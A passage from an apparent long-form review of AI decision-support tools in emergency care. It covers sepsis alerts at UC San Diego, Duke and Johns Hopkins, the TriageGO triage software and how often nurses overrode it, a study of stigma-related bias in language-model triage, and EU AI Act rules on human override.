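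Recent papers have mostly reinterpreted these findings. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* warns of the same problem with the comparison. Mirugwe calls the research a "trial", although patients were not assigned to groups, and suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it. That is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their inputs, accuracy and the effort hospitals put into introducing them. A review of emergency sepsis alerts, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), found that only three of 11 studies had measured real-world outcomes. One of the three evaluated TREWS, and the only randomised one was a single-hospital trial in Thailand.

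### COMPOSER and the San Diego nurses

UC San Diego's system, COMPOSER, went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. Every hour, a neural network (a model made of layers of simple calculations) estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. Before giving a score, the software checks whether the patient resembles those in its training data. If not, it labels the case "indeterminate" and sends no alert. Boussina and colleagues cite earlier work in which this check reduced false alarms by 75%.

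When the score passes the cut-off, the next nurse to open the patient's chart sees an alert listing the main factors behind the score. The nurse can choose "No infection suspected", "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "Will notify MD immediately". The last option lets the nurse message the doctor from within the alert. The first option silences the alert for eight hours, and the other two silence it for 12. The software sends nothing if staff have already started the standard sepsis treatments, so it avoids many of the late alerts that made Epic's first model tiresome.

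In earlier tests at the same sensitivity, only 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. In live use, nurses chose to notify the doctor about 55% of the time. If the 20% figure also held there, they passed on more than twice as many alerts as there were true ones, which suggests that they preferred to be cautious. They still held back nearly half of the alerts. The two departments had about 235 alerts a month in total, so doctors would have heard about roughly four a day.

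The authors chose to alert nurses rather than busy doctors based on their own experience, and didn't test the alternative. At Johns Hopkins, emergency clinicians answered alerts more reliably than anyone else, but their icon appeared in the patient list, where they could see it without opening a chart. Response may therefore depend as much on where the alert appears as on who gets it.

Giving the alert to a nurse can create another problem if someone treats it as an instruction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an emergency nurse in Nevada, at a hospital unconnected to these three systems, whose charge nurse told him to move a patient to a room immediately because a sepsis flag had appeared. San Diego's alert, by contrast, prompts the nurse for an opinion.

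### Whether COMPOSER saved lives

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They used data from the earlier period to model how outcomes varied with the season, the number of visits, COVID-19 and patients' age and illnesses, and then predicted what would have happened after December 2022 without COMPOSER.

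| Outcome | Before COMPOSER | Predicted without it (95% interval) | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3–84.4%) | 84.6% |
| Received enough fluid on time | 54.2% | 53.9% (48.9–58.8%) | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

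The "bundle" is the set of tests and treatments that hospitals should complete within a few hours, including lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids. The fluid figure covers patients with very low blood pressure or septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis.

The headline result is an estimated drop in the death rate of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths in five months. The death rate actually fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's prediction that the rate would have risen without the alert. A rise was quite likely, because the alert ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the size of the expected rise is rather uncertain, because the prediction was based on only two earlier winters, both affected by COVID-19.

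The improvements in treatment also look too small to have saved 22 people. If the antibiotic rate applies to all 1,152 patients, a 1.8-point increase means about 21 more people got antibiotics on time. The bundle rate rose by 5 points, or about 58 people. To have saved 22 people, the bundle would have had to prevent the deaths of more than a third of those 58, in a group whose overall risk of death was around 11%. Some patients may have benefited from faster treatment that these yes-or-no measures don't capture, but a smaller true effect seems more likely.

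COMPOSER might also have changed who counted as having sepsis, by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that help to define it. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the extra patients had milder cases, the death rate would fall even if nobody's chance of survival changed. Average severity scores were similar before and after the launch, which is evidence against this explanation. Winter infections could also account for the increase in patients.

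Bundle completion rose at both hospitals, but deaths fell significantly only at the one that treats many poorer and uninsured patients. That hospital may have had more room to improve, or splitting the data by hospital may have left too few deaths to detect a fall at the other.

The nurses' answers give some idea of how the alert might have worked. For a typical 80-year-old man who turned out to have sepsis, the researchers estimated 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The message to the doctor probably doesn't account for the whole difference of nearly seven hours, because nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked most infected, and doctors would have treated many of those sooner anyway. The 14.5-hour estimate also shows a risk of the eight-hour silence, since the software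 won't repeat the alert until most of a shift has passed, even if the nurse is wrong.

The study didn't count harm to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. The nurses also had months of surveys, teaching and feedback around the launch, so any benefit should be credited to the whole programme rather than the model alone.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes how UC San Diego has since added a large language model to handle borderline scores. A score above 0.75 still sends an alert to the nurse. Scores between 0.50 and 0.75 had often produced false alarms, so for these the language model ranks possible diagnoses. The system alerts the nurse only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model also finds a suspected bacterial infection. Software now does some of the nurse's sorting, but the nurse still decides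 whether to call the doctor.

### A nurse, a tablet and a telephone at Duke

Duke had already tried warning staff directly about deteriorating patients, but this caused alarm fatigue and did not improve outcomes. When it launched Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital on 5 November 2018, it therefore sent the alerts to nurses on the rapid response team instead of emergency staff. These nurses treat deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital and already knew sepsis well.

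*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a deep-learning model updates every emergency patient's risk of sepsis each hour, while separate rules check every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A nurse sees all the patients on a tablet as coloured cards, with black for sepsis, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and seven were at high risk.

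For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. They decide whether to treat the patient for sepsis, keep watching, or rule sepsis out. If the physician agrees to treatment, and only then, the nurse moves the patient to a list that tracks the tests and drugs due within three and six hours. The nurse calls the emergency department again if something is missing.

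For the 70-year-old with a cough, a nurse who had never met the patient would phone the doctor and ask whether the doctor was thinking about sepsis. The doctor would never see an alert. The doctor could still say no, but would have to tell the nurse instead of clicking a button.

The Sepsis Watch project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years' work for one person, not counting the students and trainees who helped. The team ran the model silently for three months and reviewed 50 high-risk cases before launch. They avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and called Sepsis Watch a tool, so that clinicians wouldn't feel that programmers were telling them how to do their jobs.

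### What the calls cost the nurses and doctors

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians a few months after the launch. The nurses liked Sepsis Watch and thought it was accurate. The physicians were less enthusiastic, and some said it had missed patients who ended up in intensive care and flagged others who had only a flare-up of lung disease.

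One physician had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call about an hour later. Sepsis Watch's inputs included doctors' own actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, because these made its predictions more accurate. The physician had already considered infection, so the call was only an interruption. Kamran and colleagues found the same problem in Epic's first model.

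Physicians at Duke admitted that they were more likely to ignore a message on the screen than a person on the telephone. The design relied on calls being harder to ignore, but this also made useless calls more disruptive than useless icons would have been. One physician described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". The system flagged up to 21 patients a day, and the physicians heard from nurses far more often than the San Diego doctors did, partly because Duke's nurses at first had to call even when treatment was under way.

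The nurses worked out how to make the calls more welcome. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided the change of shift, asked whether it was a good time, and opened with a detail from the chart to show that they had prepared. In *Repairing Innovation*, a study of how Duke introduced the system, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", which means mending working relationships that a new technology has disrupted. Most of it fell to the nurses, who had to manage doctors' feelings as well as pass on risk scores. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals rarely notice or reward it.

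Rank made the calls harder, because rapid response nurses who had barely dealt with emergency physicians before were now ringing senior doctors to suggest a diagnosis. PS News (2023), reporting on the same research, describes this challenge to the usual balance of power between doctors and nurses as one of the main difficulties. Some physicians asked the nurses whether the calls could be used against them in a lawsuit if they decided not to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. Others asked why the model had flagged a patient, and the nurses, who could see only a coloured card and a chart, didn't know.

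The nurses mostly gave way when a physician disagreed. One told Sandhu's team that it wasn't their place to argue, because the doctor knew the patient and "I'm looking at a computer screen." That division of labour is sensible, but it limits how well a telephone call can protect against a mistaken override, because the nurse only makes sure that the doctor has heard the warning.

The calls could also be delayed. Nurses sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to call, and one said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with an emergency. The model predicts sepsis within the next four hours, so a delay that long can use up much of the warning time.

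Duke acted on several of these complaints. It stopped requiring calls about patients whose physicians had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment, and it had the nurses call the bedside nurse directly about overdue treatments. The physicians also wanted to hear about cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had flagged. Similarly, some Hopkins clinicians said that wrongly dismissing an alert would change their minds.

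All this evidence comes from people close to the project. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and Elish co-wrote the developers' account of it. They still reported plenty of friction, so their criticism is easier to believe than their praise.

### What is known about results at Duke

Sendak and colleagues counted the patients that Sepsis Watch flagged but not how often physicians agreed with the nurse, so there is no override rate to compare with the 62% at Johns Hopkins. They published treatment and death rates only from before the launch, when 62% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within three hours and 8.9% died in hospital. They planned to compare these with later figures, but in 2024 Boussina and colleagues noted that no patient outcomes had yet been published.

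*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review of sepsis software, states that Sepsis Watch improved treatment. It cites the 62% as evidence, but that figure describes care before the system existed.

A newer study by Valan and colleagues, described in the same review, tested the model's accuracy on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community hospital group. According to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026), the model performed well across different health systems, which few sepsis models have done. But the study tested only the model's predictions, and a hospital that used them would still need nurses to make the calls and doctors willing to answer.

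## AI triage recommendations and the nurses who disagreed with them

Nurses make the triage decision themselves, whereas at Duke they passed on the software's warning and physicians decided what to do about it. Unlike most alerts, triage software makes a recommendation for every patient, including the many whose triage level is obvious. Nurses therefore disagree with it less often than doctors disagree with drug alerts, and their disagreements are harder to interpret.

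*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI triage software in real use. It evaluates TriageGO, which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed under the names HopScore and e-triage.

### How the software arrives at a level

The model uses the answers and measurements that the nurse usually collects. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs as age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint, current medical problems and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen). The original version, described in *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018), was a random forest, which combines the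 predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of past patients.

The model estimates the probabilities of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department, and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission.

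Suppose the model gives a 70-year-old woman with a fever and a cough a 3% chance of critical care, almost no chance of surgery and a 55% chance of admission. If the hospital's threshold for level 2 is a 5% chance of critical care, she is below it, and her high chance of admission puts her at level 3. (These numbers are invented.) The recommendation appears within seconds, and the nurse accepts it or enters another level.

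Each recommendation comes with a short written reason. The software calculates Shapley values, which measure how much each input moved the patient's predicted risk above or below the average, and writes a sentence naming the inputs with the largest values. It might mention the patient's age and low oxygen, and the nurse can then check whether someone mistyped the oxygen reading. The sentence leaves out anything the model had no data on, such as the patient's grey skin or confusion.

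Each hospital gets a model trained on its own patients. In *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), Scott Levin, who helped invent the tool, explains that this is because patients who arrive by ambulance differ between hospitals. Those at a suburban hospital in the Johns Hopkins group are usually quite ill, whereas some at the main hospital in Baltimore have used the ambulance just as transport.

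Nurses and the software can also disagree because they use different criteria. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) explains that under the Emergency Severity Index, the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends on how many tests and treatments the nurse expects the patient to need. TriageGO bases it on the chance of admission. A healthy young adult with a headache may need a blood test and a scan, which makes level 3 correct under the index, but will almost certainly go home, so the software recommends level 4. A nurse who overrides that recommendation may be applying the index as she was trained to.

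### How often nurses disagreed

At Johns Hopkins Hospital, nurses overrode the AI's triage recommendations 15% of the time in the first year and recorded their reasons, which the developers used to revise the tool. The hospital's triage coordinator described a typical case where the software rates someone "a rock-solid 4" but the nurse can see the patient is sicker.

The 15% override rate is hard to compare with the 62% for the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert or the 96% for opioid alerts in Colorado, because those alerts appear only when the software has found a possible problem, while a triage recommendation appears for every patient. In most of the 85% of cases where nurses accepted the recommendation, they would probably have chosen the same level anyway. AHRQ's *HopScore*, a US government summary of the project, gives some support for this, reporting that nurses' ratings with the ordinary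 index matched the software's 80% of the time. If the 80% and 85% figures are comparable, seeing the recommendation changed the nurse's mind in only a small share of cases.

Most hospitals using the tool also limit overrides to one level up or down from the recommendation, according to Jeremiah Hinson, another of the developers, whom Brooks quotes in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. If the software recommends level 4 and a nurse thinks the patient is a level 2, she can enter only level 3. She can still call a doctor over, but the recorded level will be one she thinks is wrong. The limit stops a careless nurse from moving a level 2 to a level 4, but it also makes disagreements look smaller in the data than they were.

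A study of an older kind of software gives some evidence on whether nurses' overrides are correct. Physician's Weekly summarises the study, which covered 229,744 patients at one large emergency department. A program calculated each patient's level on the Canadian Triage Acuity Scale, and nurses could change it. They changed 19,566 levels (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one. Patients whom nurses had moved to level 1 or 2 were at least as likely to die, be admitted or need an intensive care consultation as those whom the program had put there. Patients whom nurses had moved to level 4 or 5 had fewer of these outcomes than those whom the program had put at those levels.

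The nurses therefore seem to have been right more often than not when they changed a triage level. Part of the result could be circular, because a doctor who sees "level 2" on the chart may be more willing to admit the patient, although that can't explain a difference in deaths. The study also covers only the levels that nurses changed, so it can't show how many wrong levels they left alone.

### Before and after the software

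Taylor's team compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one north-eastern US health system, covering the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced the tool. Levin and colleagues, who later used the same data to study costs, published the counts. The figures for levels 1 and 2 below are the totals minus the other levels.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
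| Levels 1 and 2 (high acuity) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 (low acuity) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Critical-care patients recognised at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The largest change was that nurses rated far more patients as low-acuity. Those patients usually go to a fast-track area, where staff can treat them without a bed. This addresses overtriage, or rating patients as more urgent than they are, which is more common than undertriage. In a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals by Dana Sax and colleagues, nurses using the ordinary index overtriaged 28.9% of patients and undertriaged 3.3%.

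Nurses have a reason to rate patients as more urgent than they are, since nobody blames them for placing a sprained ankle at level 3. The software may have given them some protection from blame when they chose a less urgent rating. At Johns Hopkins, the share of patients at level 5, the least urgent, rose from under 1% before the tool was introduced to almost 10% afterwards. *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* reports that the tool helped nurses feel more comfortable using that level.

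A change in the patients can't easily explain the shift by itself. Low-acuity ratings rose by 12,366 in the second period, but visits rose by only 7,840, so the extra visits couldn't account for the whole increase even if all of them had been for something minor.

Recognition of critical-care patients improved by 4.3 percentage points even though the share of patients rated level 1 or 2 fell, so the ratings seem to have become more accurate as well as less urgent on average. Recognition of patients who needed emergency surgery didn't change. This is a little disappointing, because Levin had given a young patient with possible appendicitis as an example of someone the software would move up to level 2. Surgical patients are fewer, though, and many arrive with normal vital signs, which give the model little information for identifying them.

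A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The three departments launched the software between May 2021 and April 2023. For a May 2021 launch, the "before" period would be a pandemic winter and the "after" period the following summer and autumn. Spreading the launches over two years helps, since the same season wouldn't distort all three departments' results in the same way. But people were returning to emergency departments during those years regardless of the software.

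This matters most for the claims about speed. After adjusting for other factors, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool, and they say the time saved made room for 7,795 more visits. But those patients may have come because the pandemic was easing.

The same paper estimates that the extra visits brought in $15.4 million in revenue and added between $0.9 million and $12.6 million to operating margin. The lower margin figure applies if treating one more patient adds the full average cost, and the higher if it adds only the cost of supplies and drugs. A hospital that believes the higher figure has a financial reason to want nurses to accept low-acuity recommendations.

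The developers have financial interests too. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that Levin co-founded the company that sold TriageGO, Hinson was its chief medical officer, and the diagnostics firm Beckman Coulter had bought the company. Beckman Coulter also funded Taylor's study. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the same project, lists the firm as an affiliation for Levin, Hinson and Benjamin Steinhart. There is little room for bias in counts of triage levels, but more in the choice of adjustments and comparisons.

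### Nurses who agreed and nurses who didn't

Taylor's team also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the software. The news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that nurses with high agreement rates generally did better than the AI alone, while those with low rates "universally performed worse than the AI alone."

One part of this is more informative than it looks. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the software. To do better, she has to override it sometimes and be right more often than wrong when she does. The best nurses in the study therefore weren't simply obeying, and their rare overrides did good. Suppose two nurses each see 100 patients, and the software recommends the correct level for 80 of them:

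| | Overrides | Overrides that fixed a wrong level | Overrides that spoiled a correct level | Patients at the correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 12 | 9 | 3 | 86 |
| Nurse B | 30 | 9 | 21 | 68 |

Both nurses catch the same nine mistakes, but B also rejects 21 good recommendations. If their manager banned overrides, both would score 80, which would be better for B's patients but worse for A's.

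Taylor's team suggests that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of the CDS" and so known better when to follow the tool. If so, they would have been the better nurses without any software. Another possibility is that the low-agreement nurses ignored good advice and their patients did worse as a result, which would mean that nurses should follow the tool more.

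The pattern could appear even if no nurse had seen the recommendations. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient is high-risk, and the nurses' mistakes are unrelated to the software's. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong). A nurse who is right 70% of the time will agree in 62%. The nurse who agrees more often is more accurate than the software and the other is less accurate, even though the recommendations influenced neither nurse.

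Nurses also see different patients. A nurse who mostly works nights or takes the ambulance arrivals may get more of the cases the model handles badly, which would lower her agreement rate and probably her accuracy.

The hospitals' existing records could partly settle the question. Many of the same nurses presumably worked in the departments before the launch, so researchers could compare how well the two groups did without the tool. If the high-agreement nurses were already ahead by the same margin, skill is the better explanation. If the groups did equally well before the launch and the high-agreement nurses did better afterward, following the tool probably helped. Even then, the nurses who followed it might have been keener to improve and would have done so anyway.

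A randomised trial would be more convincing. The software could calculate a triage level for every patient but display it for only half, chosen at random, so that each nurse worked both with and without it. Researchers would then compare how much the tool helped nurses who had been strong at triage beforehand with how much it helped those who had been weak. Nurses might learn from the recommendations and apply what they learned to patients whose level was hidden, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Randomising whole shifts or departments might therefore be better.

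Neither design quite tests whether good nurses know when to reject a recommendation. Researchers could test this with simulated patients, though not with real ones, by having nurses write down a triage level before seeing the recommendation and making some recommendations wrong on purpose. This would distinguish nurses with good judgment, who would reject the planted errors, from those who merely trust the software.

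Until someone runs such studies, the skill explanation seems at least as likely as the other. The problem is the same as with the sepsis alert at Johns Hopkins, where patients did better when a doctor confirmed the alert, but doctors had decided which alerts to confirm. Taylor's team concludes that "the retention of human decision-making is critical". The results for the high-agreement group support that, but those for the low-agreement group don't, since its patients would have got more accurate triage levels from the software alone. Combining nurses' forecasts with a model's was also no better than using the model alone in Nover and colleagues' study of admission predictions, which epocrates summarises.

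### What triage nurses think of the recommendations

Two recent studies from Shanghai questioned triage nurses. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 nurses in nine emergency departments between June and August 2025. All had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The system uses the patient's vital signs and complaint to recommend one of four triage levels, and the nurse can reject the recommendation.

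Nurses tended to view the system more favourably if they thought it fitted the pace and routine of triage, if they could understand its reasons, and if they felt able to question, override or complain about it without being blamed, which the researchers call psychological safety. Fit had the strongest association, with a standardised coefficient of 0.48. This means that a nurse whose rating of the fit was one standard deviation higher tended to have an attitude 0.48 standard deviations more favourable. The coefficients were 0.40 for psychological safety and 0.39 for understanding the system's reasons.

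That last result is the most useful one for hospitals because it suggests that nurses like a tool more when they feel free to reject it. A manager who discourages overrides to raise acceptance could lower it instead. But the survey measured everything at one time and from the same people, so nurses who already like the system may just be more relaxed about questioning it.

Fear of errors and blame had almost no correlation with nurses' attitudes toward the system. It may have kept nurses who liked the system from planning to use it, but the confidence interval for this effect includes zero. The survey measured only what nurses intended to do, not how often they overrode recommendations.

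Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 nurses, ten of whom had used AI triage, at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025. Many expected it to save time and to even out differences between tired and rested staff. But one nurse recalled so many pop-up windows while she entered a patient's details that five or six people were queuing by the time she finished. Another said that nurses weren't unwilling to trust the AI, but "we do not know what its judgment logic is".

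Several nurses didn't know what their role was supposed to be. "Should I take the lead or should AI take the lead?" one asked. Nurses who had used the system said they could change its result, but that nobody had defined the limits of this right. Another wanted to know who would be responsible if a nurse followed the system and the patient was treated too late.

Mao and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty affects junior and senior nurses differently. Juniors may follow the AI in complicated cases because they lack the experience to challenge it. Seniors may see that it is wrong but still hesitate to change the triage level in case of a later dispute. If so, the recommendation would stand in the cases where someone should override it. This is their interpretation, and they didn't measure it. Head nurses also helped recruit the interviewees, so the interviewees may have held back some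 criticism.

American nurses have raised similar worries. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes how UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts introduced KATE, a rival tool that recommends an Emergency Severity Index level. Experienced nurses were concerned about mistakes and their own liability, and the hospital assured their union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding the tool.

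The hospital's senior director of emergency medicine says opinion changed partly because of one patient, who had a seizure about 20 minutes after a nurse disagreed with KATE about how ill the patient was. A single case like this is a poor way to judge a tool, because a nurse who correctly overrides a recommendation usually sees nothing happen. The director also reports that triage accuracy rose from about 55% to between 65% and 70%, but the director is a manager at the hospital that chose the product, and other improvement projects were under way.

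Assurances like the one at UMass may not be typical. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. In the survey, 24% said AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of those, only 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, while 31% said they weren't and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on the issue, and its survey covered all kinds of nursing and staffing decisions, so the percentages may not apply to triage.

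### Reasons for nurses to be wary

Most of the evidence for triage models concerns how well they rank patients. In October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna published a review of 27 studies in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. Across four studies of adults, models that predicted critical illness or deterioration had a pooled AUC of 0.874. The reviewers warn that this doesn't show a model beats a nurse at the cut-off a hospital would use. Few studies had tested a model at a new hospital or reported whether about 10% of patients given a 10% risk deteriorated. If the predicted risks are inaccurate, TriageGO's method of turning probabilities into levels would put patients in the wrong group even if the model ranked them well.

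The review also estimates that, for every 10,000 visits, such tools could reduce missed cases of critical illness by 12 to 38 but lead staff to wrongly treat 45 to 120 more patients as urgent. In a department with 80,000 visits a year, there would be roughly 100 to 300 fewer misses and 360 to 960 more false escalations, or one to three more false escalations a day. Many doctors would accept that trade if beds were free. In a full department, each false escalation delays another patient, who may have a critical illness that nobody has recognised yet.

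These numbers come from a scenario with assumed illness rates and cut-offs, not from hospital data. They also conflict with Taylor's results, in which nurses recognised more critical patients while rating a smaller share of all patients as urgent. Nurses and software together may do better than the scenario implies, or Taylor's before-and-after comparison may overstate the tool's benefit.

Models can also learn from past decisions that were unfair. TriageGO predicts patients' outcomes rather than copying the triage levels nurses gave them. This should help, since Sax's team found that nurses were more likely to mistriage Black patients and people from poorer neighbourhoods. But admission to hospital or intensive care is itself a doctor's decision. If doctors sent one group of patients home too readily, a model trained on those admissions would underestimate that group's risk.

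Language models bring a different problem because they work from descriptions written in ordinary words. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas. Using records from two American hospitals, they paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, choosing pairs in which only one patient later got worse. They asked several language models which patient should go first, then added one detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse and asked again. They made 221,556 comparisons in total, using 18 kinds of detail.

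With neutral summaries, the models picked the right patient well above chance. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department reversed the choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, depending on the model, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed it in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising descriptions had a larger effect than neutral descriptions of the same history, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

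Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. But Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested language models for bias by sex and race together and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They also found that these models handled missing data better than conventional ones. Jarrett's team concludes that each model needs its own test against real patients' outcomes.

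Nurses are a weak safeguard when the software gives "frequent flyers" or psychiatric patients too low a priority, because staff often take these patients less seriously too. Overriding protects patients only when the nurse doesn't make the same mistake as the software. A nurse who also underestimates the patient's urgency may accept the recommendation, which would then be recorded as agreement.

### The right to disregard a recommendation in European law

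The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires that clinicians be able to override them. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, check the quality of the training data, keep automatic logs and give hospitals clear instructions.

They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide in any case not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

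Many American hospitals let a nurse move only one level from TriageGO's recommendation. That rule would be hard to reconcile with the Act unless someone else on duty could change the level freely. A hospital would also have trouble defending a system that nobody had taught its nurses to use. One of the nurses in Shanghai feared this would happen at her hospital. The Act doesn't settle who is liable when an override turns out badly.

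These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including triage.

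## Predictions about who can be sent home

Triage software makes its recommendation within minutes of a patient's arrival. Advice about whether to admit patients or send them home comes hours later, when the doctor has examined the patient, seen the test results and usually made a plan. The advice has to contain something new to change that plan, and changing it by then means extra work for the doctor.

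The decision also depends on things that the record often leaves out. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) mentions the patient's preferences, the resources available at the time and the patient's circumstances at home. Suppose the 70-year-old with a fever and a cough has mild pneumonia. She could go home with tablets if her daughter lives with her, but perhaps not if she lives alone up three flights of stairs. She may refuse to stay. If the wards are full, admission might mean a night on a trolley in a corridor. A doctor could accept a model's estimate that she has a 4% chance of deteriorating and still either admit her or send her home.

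Doctors also rarely find out whether the advice was good. If the woman gets worse three days later, she may go to another hospital, and the doctor who sent her home may never hear about it. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins came to trust their sepsis alert partly by watching what happened to patients, which is much harder to do when the prediction covers the week after a patient goes home.

None of the studies described here reports an override rate for advice on whether to discharge a patient. The closest figure comes from an alert in Wisconsin that suggested a referral for patients the doctor had decided to discharge.

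### A banner about return visits and overdoses in Rhode Island

Emergency Department Smart Notifications went live in May 2019 in three departments of a Rhode Island hospital system. It predicts which patients will return often and which are at risk of an opioid overdose, using the hospitals' own records and data that a state exchange collects from other providers. A coloured banner appears across a high-risk patient's chart. Doctors can click it to see details, such as recent visits, and suggested next steps, or they can keep working without touching it.

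Jones, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Health Decision Support Systems and User Interface Design*, interviewed 11 emergency physicians before the launch and 12 after it; four took part both times. Before the launch, nearly all thought an overdose warning could help, because they could prescribe fewer opioids or supply naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. Only about half saw any use in a warning about frequent visits, because they could do little about them.

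After the launch, most of the physicians usually ignored the banner, especially the experienced ones. "About 90% of the time I ignore it," one said, and another admitted to "a bit of learned neglect". The 90% figure is one person's estimate from memory, which the study didn't check against a log, and it doesn't separate overrides from non-use.

Many of the reasons for ignoring the banners were sensible. A patient who often comes in with abdominal pain may be there this time with a broken arm. Doctors would already expect an 80-year-old with a dozen illnesses to have been to the hospital before. Some banners reported that a patient had screened positive without naming the problem, so the doctor had to look for it. One physician struggled to use the information "and not let it bias me", a reasonable worry given how language models in the Texas triage experiment treated frequent visitors.

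The banner was most useful when it revealed something the patient hadn't mentioned, such as a visit to another hospital a few days earlier. A couple of physicians said the opioid warning had changed what they prescribed. Another had barely used the banner until someone from the project asked for a quote about its value, then tried it and found it "pretty good". Some physicians may therefore have ignored the banner because they had never really tried it, although one who was asked for a quote is unlikely to be typical.

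Jones and colleagues didn't measure what happened to patients. Overdoses accounted for 769 of more than 220,000 visits to the three departments in 2020, or about one in 290. Because overdoses were so rare, most of the warnings about them were probably false alarms.

### Risk levels for suspected COVID-19 at Johns Hopkins

During the pandemic, a group that included two of TriageGO's developers built a tool for deciding which patients with suspected COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* (Hinson, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in five Johns Hopkins emergency departments. One model estimated a patient's chance of needing critical care within 24 hours, and another estimated the chance of needing hospital care within 72 hours. The software combined these into a risk level from 1 to 10 and displayed it at the top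 of the screen where doctors enter the disposition. The display did not interrupt them, and it linked to more detailed advice.

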